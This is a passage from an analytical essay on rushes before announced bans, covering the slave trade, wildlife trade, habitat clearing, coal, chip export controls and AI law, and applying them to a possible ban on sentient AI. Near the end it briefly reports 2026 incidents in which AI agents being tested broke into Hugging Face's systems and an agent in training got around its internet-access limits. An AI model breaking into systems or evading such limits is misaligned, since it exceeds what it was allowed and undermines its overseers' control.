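The main defence of delay is that an immediate ban was impossible. In the example above, suppose reformers can either accept the ten-year plan, under which 15,000 people arrive, or hold out for an immediate ban. If they hold out and fail, there is no ban for twenty-five years and 25,000 people arrive. Holding out leads to fewer arrivals on average only if the chance of success is above 40 percent. But reformers can often try again. If they refuse the plan and win an immediate ban within fifteen years,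 total arrivals are no higher than under the plan.

Denmark's delay is the hardest to justify. Christian VII could end the trade by decree, without a vote in parliament, and Morgan describes the trade as insignificant to the Danish economy. Ministers delayed the ban to protect the plantations, and the king hoped the delay would spare the people already enslaved a heavier burden, but mortality on St. Croix rose during that time. The government could probably have enforced a ban in 1793 about as well as it did ten years later.

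The United States probably could not have adopted a national ban in 1787. South Carolina's delegates said their state would reject a constitution that allowed one. They may have been bluffing, but the other delegates could not be sure. The committee's date of 1800 was more realistic, since it needed only a few more votes. South Carolina had an even simpler option in December 1803, when its legislators could have kept the state's existing ban on imports.

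Morgan writes that by 1807 most southern planters favoured an end to slave imports. Federal officials could also apply at least some of the new rules. The National Archives' *Slave Manifests for Charleston* lists manifests from Charleston and Beaufort, which show that captains filed the sworn lists the Act required for coastal voyages. Captains could lie on these lists, but the low estimates of smuggling suggest that the ban mostly worked.

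In Britain, the House of Lords would almost certainly have blocked an immediate ban in 1792. Morgan suggests the public might have ended the trade as early as 1788 if it could have voted on the question, but most people had no vote. By 1796 the Terror in France and the revolt in Saint-Domingue had made abolition look dangerous to many in Parliament. But Britain could enforce a ban once Parliament agreed, and in 1807 it gave merchants only five weeks to send out their last ships.

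The British case also shows that a delayed ban can be better than a failed campaign for an immediate one. Dundas's plan would have ended the trade less than eight years after the vote of April 1792, but captains landed captives legally for almost sixteen. Assuming the ban held and imports otherwise stayed constant, fewer captives would have arrived under his plan unless imports more than doubled during the notice period. But the Lords did not accept a delayed ban either, so his compromise gave up immediate abolition without securing a later date for it.

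In Cuba and Brazil, an immediate ban would have been hard to obtain and harder to enforce. Spain agreed to a ban only after long pressure and a promise of £400,000. In July 1820, almost two months after the last legal departure date, naval officials in Havana were still inspecting the brig *Amable Joaquina* for a voyage to Africa, an inspection that Alonso Sansón includes among the records of the slave trade. Spain might have agreed to an earlier date if Britain had offered more, but officials in Havana probably would not have treated that date any differently.

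Britain had considerable power over Brazil in 1826, because the new country needed recognition, and might have been able to insist on a shorter notice period. But even the three-year agreement was deeply unpopular in Brazil. Naval force mattered more than the date. According to Lambais and Palma, in 1810 Britain captured 17 of the 32 slave ships then active, which led five of Salvador's main commercial houses to close, although Brazil had not banned the trade. The trade later recovered, and ended only after Britain threatened in 1850 to enter Brazilian ports and seize ships.

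Delay was therefore hardest to avoid where governments were least able or willing to enforce a ban. Governments that could have enforced an early ban, such as those of Denmark and South Carolina, chose to allow more slave imports first.

### What made surges larger or smaller

Buyers responded more to how close the deadline was than to how long they had known about it. Americans knew about the 1808 date for twenty years but imported slaves most heavily in the last two, as the buyer's arithmetic predicts. A government can still create an early rush by lending buyers money, as the Danish state did.

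Buyers also needed somewhere to put more people to work. The clearest surge was where planters were expanding onto new cotton land. In Jamaica, where demand had weakened since the 1790s, merchants were left with unsold captives before the final deadline. The effect of a deadline is harder to measure where there was new land, because planters would have bought many people anyway, but they also had more reason to worry about future shortages.

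Uncertainty about a ban could either delay purchases or hasten them. Planters in the United States had little reason to pay interest on early purchases when a ban might never happen, and this probably restrained buying for years. But merchants in Havana who expected a ban without knowing its date had reason to send ships immediately. Governments could therefore cause a rush before announcing anything if they negotiated slowly.

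Shipping rules were probably the most useful restraint. Weaker demand explains part of the difference between Jamaica and Charleston in 1807, but planters who wanted to buy ahead of a ban still needed merchants with ships, and only Britain had limited the fleet in advance.

Bans elsewhere could weaken this restraint, because experienced traders with ships would look for a new market. Force and Venegas Fornias (2025) report in *Cuba as a Center of the Atlantic Slave Trade* that after Britain and the United States banned the trade, Cuban slavers made large fortunes and reinvested them in the island's plantations. The new plantations needed more workers, so the earlier bans helped to create both the fleet and some of the demand behind Havana's surge.

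## Rushes before other announced limits, from wildlife to AI chips

Historians of the slave trade have few reliable yearly figures and hardly any markets unaffected by the bans to use for comparison. Economists who study recent restrictions have trade permits, forest surveys and monthly delivery records, so they can test more directly whether people rush to act before a rule takes effect. Buying timber or coal early is not morally comparable to buying people, but the timing of the purchases can be compared.

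### Trade in species facing a ban

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) has regulated cross-border trade in wildlife since 1975. It prohibits commercial trade in species on its Appendix I and allows restricted trade in those on Appendix II. A ban usually starts 240 to 420 days after someone proposes it, according to ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, so traders get about a year's warning. They cannot be sure the member countries will approve the proposal, much as British planters could not be sure of abolition in 1792.

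Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007), in *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, argued that last-minute bans can increase trading, because traded volumes tend to rise before the bans take effect. They also noted that the price of rhino horn in South Korea rose by 400 percent in the two years after CITES banned the trade, and that poaching of black rhinos increased. Horn keeps well in storage, and a dealer who borrowed at 8 percent a year to buy it two years early would have needed a price rise of only about 17 percent to break even. Early buying would therefore have been very profitable, unlike on St. Croix, where prices did not jump.

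Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union objected that many proposals on elephants since 1989 had not produced a similar response in illicit trade. Her example shows that a proposal does not always set off a rush, but it only partly answers Rivalan and colleagues, whose main finding was about legal trade.

The largest later study, *International trade and the survival of mammalian and reptilian species* (Mialon, Klumpp and Williams, 2022), examined all 41 mammal and 20 reptile species that received CITES bans between 1979 and 2018. It found large spikes in legal trade before the reptile bans but not before the mammal bans. It also compared changes in the conservation status of banned species with changes among species without a ban. According to Clark (2022), in *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals*, bans were associated with a fall of up to 17 percent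 in the probability that a mammal species was endangered or worse, and a rise of up to 42.6 percent in that probability for reptiles.

Mialon and colleagues suggest that reptiles were easier to rush to market. Many of the mammals were far larger and heavier, so they were harder to ship, while turtles and tortoises are easy to catch. Reptiles in the pet trade are also less likely to survive transport, so each sale may require more captures. A shortage of ships could also limit a rush in the slave trade.

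It is less certain that the spikes made the reptiles more endangered. Twenty species is a small sample, and the researchers had no historical data on other conservation measures. A reptile that was losing its habitat might have declined after the ban even if nobody had rushed to trade it. Mialon concluded that governments should ban trade earlier, while a species is only near threatened. The last specimens of a nearly extinct animal are expensive, which makes a final rush more intense and recovery harder.

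Other researchers found little evidence that trade rises before a ban, according to an undated seminar abstract from EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. They say their result differs because earlier studies did not account for countries joining CITES over time. A new member starts filing trade reports, so recorded trade can grow even if the number of animals sold does not. A country that joined during a notice period could therefore create an apparent surge on its own. But the abstract gives too little detail to show how much of the earlier result it overturns.

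The CITES trade database has other weaknesses. Heid and Márquez-Ramos (2020), in *Wildlife Trade Policy and the Decline of Wildlife*, explain that it covers only species already on the CITES lists. Researchers can therefore study a move from restricted trade to a ban, but they have no earlier figures for newly listed species. The figures come from permits, with no clear rules for converting them into volumes, and they omit illegal trade. Heid and Márquez-Ramos studied animal populations instead. They found that populations were about 20 percent larger 11 to 15 years after a listing, mainly in countries with strong enforcement. So even if traders rush before some listings, the average long-run effect on populations seems to be positive.

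CITES sometimes sets much longer delays. At its nineteenth conference, member countries agreed to restrict trade in three genera of trumpet trees and 14 species of cumaru after a two-year delay. The wildlife-trade organisation TRAFFIC warned in *CITES COP19 Decisions and listings come into force* that the delay could encourage people to over-harvest and stockpile the timber. TRAFFIC gave this warning before anyone could measure the result, but timber is a likely candidate for early buying because cut wood can be stored for years and costs its owner little beyond interest and storage.

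### Landowners and the red-cockaded woodpecker

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 bars landowners from damaging the habitat of a protected species living on their land. Before the species arrives, they can legally destroy the features that would attract it. A forest owner who expects an endangered bird to move in therefore has a reason to cut the trees first.

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether owners did this in North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in mature pine forest and can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Federal guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Leaving 200 acres of mature pine standing could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber sales.

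They used government surveys of 1,199 forest plots from 1984 and 1990. Owners had cut 385 of the plots by 1990. They measured the risk of regulation by counting the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They then estimated how likely the owner was to harvest, allowing for the age and value of the timber, the quality of the site and the type of pine. The table gives the results for colonies within 15 miles.

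| Age of the trees | Chance of harvest with no colonies nearby | Chance of harvest with many colonies nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger. Lueck and Michael think this difference probably comes from a few owners who cut much earlier, not from everyone cutting slightly earlier. If one owner in ten harvested at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. One landowner, Ben Cone, shortened his harvest cycle from 80 years to 40 in response to the growing number of woodpeckers on his land.

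By these estimates, owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 additional acres of mature pine from 1984 to 1990, or 0.5 to 1.6 percent of the suitable private forest in the region. But the cutting was concentrated where the birds lived. In the Sandhills, the area with the most woodpeckers, the lost forest could have housed between 21 and 67 colonies under ideal conditions, compared with only 84 colonies on private land there in the early 1980s.

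The lower figures are weaker than they look because they depend on the 5-mile count, which, unlike the 10-mile and 15-mile counts, had no statistically significant effect on harvesting. The study also compares different places instead of following owners before and after a rule changed, so an unmeasured difference between woodpecker areas and other pine forest could explain part of the result. It cannot show whether the Act reduced woodpecker habitat overall, because the Act also stopped owners from cutting forest where the birds already lived.

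Other studies support the main finding but differ on who cut early. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut. Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found a response among forestry companies but not among other private owners. Michael's result is puzzling because owners managing purely for timber would usually cut at 30 to 35 years anyway, while owners like Cone, who kept old trees for hunting or scenery, had far more cutting to bring forward.

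Early cutting seems to have faded once the government made the rule less costly. In 1992 federal officials drafted guidance that roughly halved the forest an owner had to protect. From 1995 owners could join a programme called Safe Harbor, in which they protected an agreed number of birds and faced no further restrictions if more arrived. Lueck and Michael (2004) found early cutting in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. They do not prove that the new policies caused the change, but one would expect it if owners were weighing the cost of regulation.

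The woodpecker rule had no start date, so landowners were responding to a continuing risk. The draining of wetlands in North Carolina was more like a rush before an announced ban. After state regulators proposed stricter drainage rules, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly area within a few months, according to a 1999 newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. If the figure is right, the surge was as sharp as Charleston's, but nobody seems to have separated the effect of the proposal from other reasons for draining land.

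### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

Sellers can rush as well as buyers. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that when owners of coal or oil expect a future climate policy to reduce their sales, they extract more now. The price then falls, people burn more fuel, and pollution rises before the policy begins. He called this the green paradox.

*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested the idea on the US Acid Rain Program. President George H. W. Bush signed the programme into law on 15 November 1990, and its limit on sulphur dioxide from power plants began on 1 January 1995. This gave mine owners just over four years' notice, about the same as buyers had in South Carolina. If Sinn was right, coal should have become cheaper during those years, and power plants should have used more of it and bought more of the high-sulphur coal that the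 programme would soon make expensive to burn.

Coal prices on the spot market, where plants buy for prompt delivery, were about 9 percent lower in 1990 to 1992 than in the previous three years. The announced limit may not have caused the drop, because the cost of moving coal by rail was falling in the same years and every plant faced the same national market, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Prices also recovered in 1993 and 1994, when the deadline was closest. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that a seven-month miners' strike in 1993 explains this recovery.

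They could test coal use more rigorously because the 1995 limit applied first to the oldest and dirtiest plants. They compared these with other plants in the same states, most of which already had to meet federal standards. The two groups had followed similar trends before the announcement, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. After the announcement, the older plants did not increase their coal use significantly relative to the others. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise of around 10 percent in a single year, but they rule out anything like the tripling of imports at Charleston.

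Older plants that bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market did respond, increasing their coal use by about 14 percent relative to other older plants. Most plants had contracts with mines that lasted about ten years on average, so they could not take much advantage of a temporary fall in price. Contrary to the theory's third prediction, the plants bought coal with less sulphur. Some states required utilities to get advance approval of their plans for meeting the new limit, which may have made managers cautious.

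Whether the product could be used later probably mattered too. Power plants have to generate electricity when it is needed, so burning extra coal in 1993 could not supply power in 1995. Planters who bought people before a ban could force them to work for decades after it. People have more reason to rush when what they acquire will still be useful, and legal to keep, after the restriction begins.

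### Chinese purchases before US chip controls

Advanced AI chips remain useful for several years, and Chinese companies can keep those they have already imported when the United States restricts further exports. The US government has usually given little formal notice of its controls. It announced the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022, and the main rules on chips took effect two weeks later. Buyers who wanted to stock up before later restrictions had to anticipate them, as Havana's merchants did before the treaty of 1817.

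Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the 2022 rules by making slower versions that it could still sell in China. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies, worried about new controls, had ordered about $5 billion of these chips. Nvidia was to deliver about $1 billion worth that year and the other $4 billion in 2024. On 17 October 2023 the US government extended the controls to the slower chips, to take effect about a month later. Six days later it told Nvidia that the restrictions applied immediately. Most of the reported orders were still undelivered when the ban began, so counting orders would greatly overstate the stockpile.

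Orders also exceeded deliveries in 2025 for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. Press reports put Chinese orders at $16 billion or more in the first three months of the year. On 9 April US officials told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, and said it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion. The two periods do not match exactly, but the shortfall was clearly large. Fear of a ban was only one possible motive for the orders. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a very popular AI model in January, and other firms wanted chips to run it.

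Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies including Huawei and Baidu were also stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, from Samsung in anticipation of US controls. The United States announced the controls that December. According to Reuters, China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024, but without a comparable share for earlier years, it is unclear how much the trade had grown.

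Chipmaking machines had the clearest deadline. The Dutch government published new export rules in June 2023, but ASML, which dominates the market for lithography machines, had licences to ship most of the affected models until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, then fell to 39 percent in the fourth. Chinese customs recorded imports of about $1.1 billion of lithography machines from the Netherlands in December, about ten times as much as a year earlier.

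These deliveries are weaker evidence of a rush than their timing suggests. ASML said it was largely filling older orders, mostly for less advanced machines, that it could not supply while other customers were taking its output. China's share also reached 49 percent in the first quarter of 2024, after the deadline, when it should have fallen if the deadline alone had caused the surge. December fits a rush better, but each machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so a few extra can change a monthly total considerably.

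### Start dates and exemptions in AI law

Laws on AI itself also give developers notice, and some exempt existing products. The European Union's AI Act set duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, from 2 August 2025. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy, and developers of the most capable models must also meet safety requirements. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so releasing a model just before the duties began could give its developer two more years to meet them.

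The exemption seems to have mattered little to at least one company. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify. The model may not have been ready sooner, but a company that cared greatly about the extra time would have tried hard to launch a week earlier. OpenAI had also agreed in July to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for these duties, and the EU could not fine developers of such models until August 2026. Developers also replace their models quickly, so an exemption for one model is soon of little use.

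The Act's exemption for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, could last much longer. Under the original text, a system on the market before 2 August 2026 did not have to meet the high-risk duties unless its design changed significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. A company selling to private customers therefore had a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements.

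In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU adopted a postponement in 2026. A later start gives companies more time to launch systems under the old rules if the cut-off for the exemption moves too. But companies that expect another postponement have less reason to hurry. Danish planters also hoped for a postponement, but they did not get one.

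American states have given shorter notice. California's law on the most capable AI models, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report on safety and intended uses when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. Developers could avoid this particular duty by releasing a model in December, but the largest ones had little to gain by hurrying because they were already publishing similar reports voluntarily.

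Companies sometimes hold back products because of regulation. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handled both images and text in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection law already in force, so it was not responding to a future date. No one has shown whether any developer hurried or delayed a model because of the start dates in the AI Act or the state laws. This cannot be determined from release dates alone, because companies launch new models every few months and some launches will fall just before a deadline by chance.

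## Whether notice of a limit on sentient AI would start a rush

No government appears to have set a date for a ban on sentient AI, so there is no surge to measure. But researchers have proposed several limits, and the wording of each affects what a developer could gain by finishing a system before it takes effect.

### Proposals to limit sentient AI

*Artificial Suffering* (2021), by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. His *Should we fear* (2018) had urged EU politicians to adopt a similar moratorium. Metzinger argues that nobody can calculate the risk of artificial suffering, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. Self-conscious machines could eventually far outnumber humans, and he expects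 that some of them would be able to suffer. He considers it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it.

The moratorium applies to research, so its wording would not clearly stop a company from running a conscious system it already had. It also leaves a large grey area, because a company that trains a model only to write software is not aiming at consciousness and would break the ban only if it knew it risked creating a conscious system. Further research could lead governments to lift the ban before 2050 or extend it, but Metzinger concedes that this research might also produce the first suffering machine.

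Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, objects that Metzinger makes a category error by giving imaginary machines the properties of living creatures. Krzanowski accepts the proposed moratorium only as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development. But he also wrongly attributes to Metzinger the view that every conscious system suffers. Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states it wants to avoid, and cannot distance itself from them. His argument requires only a real possibility that some machine will meet all four conditions, so Krzanowski's objection does not address much of it.

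Other advocates want governments to prevent the creation of artificial sentience, at least until people know how to treat such systems well. Some would also accept a ban on artificial suffering alone, which would let developers create systems with neutral or pleasant experiences. This narrower ban would be harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to judge how a system feels as well as whether it feels anything.

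Recent academic proposals are mostly narrower. Caviola's *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes slowing development, possibly through a temporary moratorium, as a "more controversial option". It also discusses limiting mass production to AI systems whose sentience or lack of it is clear to experts. A company could then build one system whose sentience is uncertain but not run millions of copies. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) calls the option of a global ban "fleeting and perhaps unrealistic" and argues that well-chosen prohibitions might achieve most of the benefit. It also suggests a tax on creating or using systems that show signs of moral status.

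A limit on sentient AI could miss systems that matter morally for other reasons. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system without experiences could still count as a person if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. If so, developers could obey a ban on sentient AI and still create persons.

### Who supports a ban

Support for such a limit varies greatly with the group surveyed and the question asked. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in February and March 2025. They asked whether a moratorium until 2040 on creating digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) would be good or bad if enforcement were not a problem. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the average answer was 5.1, and 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. Caviola and Saad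 warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

AI researchers in general are more hostile. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. Among the researchers, 66 percent opposed outright government bans on AI systems with subjective experience. Among the public, 31 percent supported such bans and 41 percent opposed them. More of the public supported restraint by the companies themselves, with 41 percent agreeing that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31 percent disagreeing. An earlier US survey found majority support for a ban, so the result may depend heavily on the wording.

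Newer polls show unease about AI in general but provide little information about views on sentience. In February 2026, 63 percent of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In June, most of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban. According to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026), support for strict rules, including a ban on developing sentient AI, also depends on how much people trust the government, the AI industry and AI systems.

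Governments have also done little to prepare. Caviola and Saad knew of none that had a plan for the possible emergence of digital minds. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) has since proposed a way to compare how well countries are preparing. For now, much like American planters in the 1790s, developers have little reason to expect a ban or to spend money on acting before one takes effect.

### Would a long moratorium do harm?

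The harm a moratorium would do depends mainly on whether developers can build advanced AI without making it sentient. Some critics think they probably cannot. Many kinds of animals seem to be sentient, which suggests that sentience helps with intelligent behaviour, and many theories of consciousness would allow it to arise in a wide range of complex systems. If advanced AI is sentient by default, a moratorium lasting decades would stop most of the field, and people would die because medical advances came later. Enforcing the moratorium might also require intrusive surveillance.

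Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raised related objections to a six-month pause proposed in 2023. It argued that a US moratorium would delay benefits in medicine and education, would not bind other countries, and would be nearly impossible to enforce without whistleblowers. Companies use data and computing power for many lawful purposes, so inspectors would have no rare ingredient like uranium to look for. Lawmakers would also struggle to define which systems the pause covered.

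Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected that delaying sentient AI would do little harm, because AI without consciousness would keep improving. They thought that if a ban slowed all AI, it could leave more time to make AI safe. Supporters of a ban add that governments can lift it later, but would struggle to undo the creation of millions of sentient systems that people already rely on.

Laws against mistreating AI, which critics say could protect sentient systems without any delay, would work only if people could tell what harms a system. Metzinger argues for a moratorium because he thinks they cannot. The critics' stronger objection is that decades of research might leave people no better able to recognise artificial suffering. People would then have given up a great deal without solving the problem the moratorium was meant to solve, though it would have prevented any suffering the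 systems would otherwise have experienced in the meantime.

Other objections depend on one's values. A temporary ban could become permanent and prevent many happy lives, which would be a serious loss only if creating additional happy beings is good in itself. A ban could also prevent small, early experiments that might teach people how to treat digital minds, though those experiments would involve creating such minds before people know how to treat them.

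### A surge before the ban or after it

Caviola and Saad's respondents worried about a surge after a moratorium. Chips and techniques would improve during it, so developers could suddenly create very large numbers of digital minds once it ended. The reasons Caviola and Saad list do not include a rush beforehand, but their question concerned a moratorium starting immediately, so respondents had no notice period to consider. Metzinger did not propose a delayed start either. The case for or against an earlier rush is therefore an inference from past restrictions and from how companies build AI.

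A notice period would carry some risk even if nobody hurried. The survey's median estimates of the chance that a digital mind would exist were 4.5 percent by 2025, 20 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. On these figures, if governments had announced in 2025 a ban starting in 2030, there would have been roughly a 16 percent chance of the first digital mind arriving during the notice period. An effective ban from 2030 to 2040 would have prevented a further 20 percent chance, so the five-year notice period would have carried more than three-quarters as much risk as the ban would have prevented in ten years.

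### Why developers might hurry

A trained AI model is a computer file, and the company that made it can run as many copies as its chips allow. A planter who bought enslaved people early had to buy each one separately and risked losing them to disease. A model does not die, and a developer that finished one a day before the ban could use it for every copy it ran for years afterwards.

Models lose commercial value as rivals release better ones. In the slave buyer's formula, this loss takes the place of deaths. If a model loses half its value in a year and interest is 8 percent, finishing it a year early pays only if the cost of an equally useful model more than doubles. That would normally discourage hurrying. But a ban on training would stop rivals from making better models of the same kind, so the last legal ones could stay valuable for as long as the ban lasted.

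Exemptions for existing products would strengthen this motive. The EU's AI Act gives some systems already on the market more time to comply or lasting relief from its duties, and lawmakers could easily treat existing models the same way under a sentience ban. Even a developer that didn't want to rush might also do so if it expected a competitor to own the only advanced model that customers could legally use for the next decade.

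AI companies already act on restrictions they expect. Chinese firms, for example, ordered chips ahead of US export controls. But buying hardware early is much easier than finishing a new model early.

### Why a rush might be small

Developers want capable systems, which may not need to be sentient. Most members of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. Among the AI researchers surveyed, no majority thought it necessary for any of the capabilities listed. If subjective experience is unnecessary, developers could respond to a ban by building systems without it. Planters on St. Croix had no comparable substitute for the people they enslaved.

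Metzinger gives one reason why that substitute could be worse. Suffering might help a system learn faster by giving it a motive that it could not switch off and that applied to many kinds of task. Companies would then have a commercial reason to create suffering, even if they did not want to cause it. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey were divided over whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as by-products of other work.

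Nobody can reliably tell which AI systems a sentience ban would cover, whereas a slave trader in 1807 knew exactly what the law was about to forbid. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, both groups gave a median estimate of 60 percent for how likely people would be to recognise subjective experience in an AI system that had it. A developer who thinks its next model won't be sentient has no reason to finish it before a sentience ban. Openly hurrying would also invite people to ask why the developer expected the ban to apply.

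But this uncertainty could have the opposite effect if lawmakers used an indirect test, such as banning models that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train, on the theory that larger models are more likely to be sentient. Such a limit would be easier to enforce than one based on sentience itself. But developers of all large models would then face the deadline, whatever they believed about sentience, so many more companies would have a reason to hurry.

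Chips and electricity also limit how fast developers can work, as the supply of ships limited slave traders. A large data centre takes a long time to build and power, so a company could not build much with a few months' notice, but it could move chips from serving customers to training. Suppose it uses half its chips for training and then adds another quarter of the total. If the work divides perfectly, a nine-month training run would take six months. With several years' notice, the company could also build more data centres. Longer notice could therefore produce a larger rush, even though buyers in the slave trade mostly responded to how near the deadline was.

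Competition may already push developers to train new models about as fast as they can, so a deadline might not speed up training much. But companies could still finish sooner by cutting back on safety tests, or by stopping a training run early and accepting a weaker model. A rush might therefore lower the quality and safety of the models finished before the limit more than it raised their number.

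A large rush is most plausible if the ban covers most advanced AI and exempts existing models. If sentience turns out to be easy to separate from capability, developers would have much less reason to hurry, and a long moratorium would do less harm.

### Captured people and new systems

The comparison with the slave trade concerns the timing of decisions and does not imply that enslaved people and AI systems are alike. Enslaved Africans were people, and traders captured them and took them from their families and homes. Their capacity to suffer was never in real doubt, even though the law treated them as property. During a notice period, traders could seize someone who would otherwise have remained free.

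The moral status of AI systems is uncertain, and a rush would create new systems rather than seize existing ones. If the systems felt nothing, the rush would not harm them, although it could still endanger people by encouraging careless work. If they suffered, developers would have created new suffering. If their lives were good, some people would see the rush as a benefit. Caviola and Saad's respondents leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have positive welfare overall, but there was no consensus.

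A slave ship could land only the people it carried, so arrivals during the notice period include most of the people a surge directly added. An AI rush, by contrast, might produce only a handful of new models before the deadline and a very large number of copies after it. The median estimates in Caviola and Saad's survey suggest that within five years of the first digital mind, such minds could have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

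### Banning training or banning copies

How much a developer gains by rushing depends heavily on whether a ban covers running a model as well as training it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government announces a ten-year ban on a certain kind of model. If a developer spends $2 billion, it can finish such a model one month before the ban starts. It would then run 100,000 copies, each earning $10,000 a year after running costs, or $1 billion a year in total. A copy-year is one copy running for one year, and the table ignores interest.

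| | Ban on training only | Ban on training and running |
|---|---|---|
| Time the model can legally run | 10 years and 1 month | 1 month |
| Copy-years before the ban ends | about 1,008,000 | about 8,300 |
| Earnings before the $2 billion cost | $10.1 billion | $83 million |
| Gain or loss from hurrying | gain of $8.1 billion | loss of $1.9 billion |

If only training is illegal, rushing to train a model before the ban is very profitable. At 8 percent interest, the ten years' earnings have a present value of about $6.7 billion, more than three times the cost. A regulator who counted new models during the notice period would record an increase of only one, but that model would account for more than a million copy-years. If the developer adds chips and runs 50 percent more copies each year, the total over the ten years rises to about 11.3 million.

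If the ban also makes running copies illegal, the developer would expect to lose money on any model finished less than two years before the ban, because it needs two years of earnings to recover its $2 billion. Announcing the ban early could then reduce the number of new models during the notice period.

The developer also has to guess whether the government will keep its word. If it sees more than about a one-in-five chance that officials will let existing copies run for the ten years, hurrying is profitable on average. Danish planters kept asking for an extension, and companies with millions of customers might expect to get one. A developer would also have reason to hurry if it could finish the model at home and run it in a country without the ban, or store it until the ban ended and then resume with an advantage over its rivals.

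Lawmakers would need to decide whether starting another copy of a model counts as creating another being. If each running copy has its own experiences, a ban on creation should arguably cover copying, because a law that counted only trained models would let a developer create a million separate beings from one model. Lawmakers would also need to decide how much a developer could update an exempt model before it counted as a new one.

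### Stopping without notice

A ban that takes effect on the day it is announced leaves no time to rush. The main evidence that AI companies can stop work suddenly comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest such training run it had planned stayed on hold until 28 August.

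Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had similarly paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI went further after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as running them with access to tools.

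These pauses show that large developers can halt important training at short notice, and that a pause can cover some uses of a model as well as its training. They also weaken the argument that competition leaves developers no time for delays. OpenAI accepted a delay of at least two weeks for safety reasons, though a company facing a permanent deadline might have been less willing to wait.

The pauses do not show that a government could impose such a stop. Each company chose what to pause and for how long, and could restart when it was satisfied with its own safeguards. The companies were worried about security problems, which threatened their own business, whereas artificial suffering might do their business no harm. The pauses also did not bind anyone else. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier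 model* (2026). A halt of a few weeks is also weak evidence that a company would comply for ten years.

The pauses provide no evidence about whether advance notice causes a rush, because nobody outside the companies knew about them beforehand. A law would be harder to keep secret, since legislators hold hearings and publish drafts. Developers could start hurrying when a ban looked likely, as merchants in Havana apparently did before the treaty of 1817. Brookings argued in 2023 that no US government body had clear legal authority to order a training moratorium, so an American ban would probably need an act of Congress. Making the ban take effect immediately would remove the official notice period, but developers could still rush during the months of debate before it passed.

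### Designs for a ban with notice

A government that cannot act immediately could still exempt only models finished before it announced the ban. Suppose it announces in March 2027 that a ban will start in March 2028. A developer that finishes a new model in December 2027 could use it for only three months. With the figures in the example above, it would earn $250 million on a $2 billion investment. The developer could still use the year before the ban to move customers to other products, but not to create an exempt model.

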